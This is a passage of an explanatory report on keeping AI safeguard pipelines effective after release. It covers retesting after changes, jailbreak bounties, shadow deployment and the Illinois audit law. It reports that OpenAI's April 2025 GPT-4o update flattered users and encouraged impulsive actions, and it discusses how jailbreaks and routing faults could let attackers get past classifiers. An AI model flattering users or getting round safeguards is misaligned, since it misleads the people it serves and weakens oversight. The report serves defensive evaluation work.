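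Outside review can still be superficial if the developer chooses everything the reviewer examines. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute published a case study on how the choice of attacks can make evaluations of monitors misleading. Reviewers should therefore be able to run their own attacks, inspect failed tests and put their own estimates into the uplift model. They could then report which assumptions the decision depends on, even if they cannot prove them wrong.

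### Changes that make old evidence invalid

The evidence for the third claim, that the safeguards will stay in place, is thin. Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and the lack of outsiders likely to have both the motive and ability to remove the safeguards. But a developer can also accidentally weaken them through an ordinary update.

| Change | Evidence it can make invalid | What to test again |
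|---|---|---|
| A new model behind old classifiers | Refusal rates, probe accuracy and estimates of what an attacker could gain | Dangerous capabilities, refusals, probes and the whole pipeline |
| A moved threshold | Miss rate and false refusal rate | Known attacks and harmless requests |
| A new tool for an agent | The list of harmful actions and the policies that limit them | Prompt injections, including their effects through the tool |
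| A new route to the model | The assumption that all traffic reaches every layer | Marked harmless requests, then attacks |
| A newly published jailbreak | The estimated effort an attacker needs | Variants of the jailbreak, then the uplift model |

A newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic reports in its system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a narrower claim than saying nobody has found a jailbreak.

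Testers sometimes use one model to test the safeguards for another. SC Media reports that the company 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to create ransomware using Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards, and failed. This result is useful evidence about the classifiers in those safeguards, but weaker evidence about Fable 5 itself, because a more capable model might understand a disguised request that Opus 4.8 would not.

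The same model can behave differently depending on how users access it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its Claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. A good result on the website therefore can't replace a test of the developer interface.

Even when only one part has changed, a short end-to-end test is worthwhile, since the change may have affected a connection that nobody expected.

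### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

Even careful testing of a new version can miss a fault that users soon notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

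OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as the separate changes. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and an end-to-end test can miss a fault that nobody has decided to measure. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

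The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and undesirable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the measurements look good. This commitment also addresses the bias towards release, because a favourable average no longer automatically outweighs a tester's objection. OpenAI planned an optional early trial for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates.

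### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In OpenAI's case the model itself had changed, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025 that came from the systems that run its models.

The first bug appeared on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse on August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

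The second bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally inserted the wrong characters, such as Thai text in an answer to an English question. The third came from a rewrite of the code that selects each word. Anthropic had removed a workaround dating from December 2024, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the software that prepares code for Anthropic's chips.

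Anthropic normally tested changes with benchmarks, safety tests and manual checks, and released them to a small group first. Its tests missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also varied between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month.

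The first bug affected 0.8% of requests, so a tester who sent 100 independent requests through the live system would have a 45% chance of never encountering it. Anthropic's routing tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server, so 100 messages in one conversation would reveal little more than one message would. The bugs reduced the quality of answers, and Anthropic does not report that they weakened its safeguards. But if a similar fault sent traffic to servers without a classifier, an attacker who reached such a server might stay there for the whole conversation.

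Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, though the fix reached some cloud platforms later. The company developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release and began building better tools for investigating users' reports.

### Regression tests and shadow deployment

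A regression test checks that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. For a safeguard pipeline, the tests should include every jailbreak that has worked, several variants of each, and harmless requests that the pipeline once wrongly refused. The developer should keep some variants out of training so that a classifier can't pass just by memorizing them. Anthropic's third bug suggests also adding a test for every workaround, so that engineers find any fault it masks before they remove it.

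A shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic used for its production classifiers, lets a developer compare a new classifier with the old one on real traffic before the new one can block anything. Suppose the old classifier flags 500 exchanges in a million and the new one flags 520, with 400 in common. Reviewers can look for new misses among the 100 that only the old one flagged, and for new false alarms among the 120 that only the new one flagged. This method is a poor test of resistance to adaptive attacks, because attackers get no response from the new classifier and so cannot adjust to it.

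### Bounties and reports from outsiders

A bounty that stays open after release gives outsiders a reason to report new jailbreaks. In a hypothetical example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Fable 5's public pre-launch bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, according to SC Media. It produced only two jailbreaks, both limited to particular tasks that Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. After the model's return in July 2026, Anthropic opened a new programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks.

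The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI say bounties could help keep safeguards effective after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warn, according to Professional Security, that companies without processes for dealing with reports may mishandle them.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix them once they know.

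### Response times and authority to withdraw a model

A developer should set separate targets for noticing a problem, confirming it and fixing it. Anthropic deployed a fix for its routing bug 30 days after the bug began, and much of that time passed before it started investigating. Repairing Fable 5 in June 2026 took less than three weeks, which was within Clymer and colleagues' one-month limit but much slower than their daily retraining. Anthropic has since said it is creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and will share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing.

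Someone also needs the authority to act before the investigation is complete. The developer can decide in advance who may tighten a threshold, limit access to vetted users or withdraw the model, and what evidence each step requires. If the person on duty has to wait for executives to meet, a fast attack may be over before anyone responds. OpenAI's quick change to the system prompt shows why a temporary measure is useful while a full withdrawal is under way.

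Clymer and colleagues suggest practising these responses before release. A drill should include restoring the previous version, because that version may lack recent fixes. The developer should keep running regression tests on any old model it might need to restore.

### Audits under Illinois law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that similar laws in California and New York do not require annual independent audits.

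The Act addresses some incentives that could bias an audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions where necessary to protect trade secrets or security.

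The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to attack the pipeline or judge whether its safeguards are strong enough, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. Exaggerating its safety case would still be legally risky, because the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

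Developers must also publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a model, and their frameworks must describe how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A lower classifier threshold or a new route leaves the model unchanged, so neither would clearly require a report. A developer could close this gap by listing such changes in its framework as reasons to retest. Since the Act requires developers to comply with their frameworks, the auditor could then check whether the developer had retested.

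Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Failing to report an incident or arrange an audit can cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The definition mostly requires actual harm, though it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that the developer fixes before anyone misuses it would normally not count, so the state may never learn how often safeguards came close to failing.
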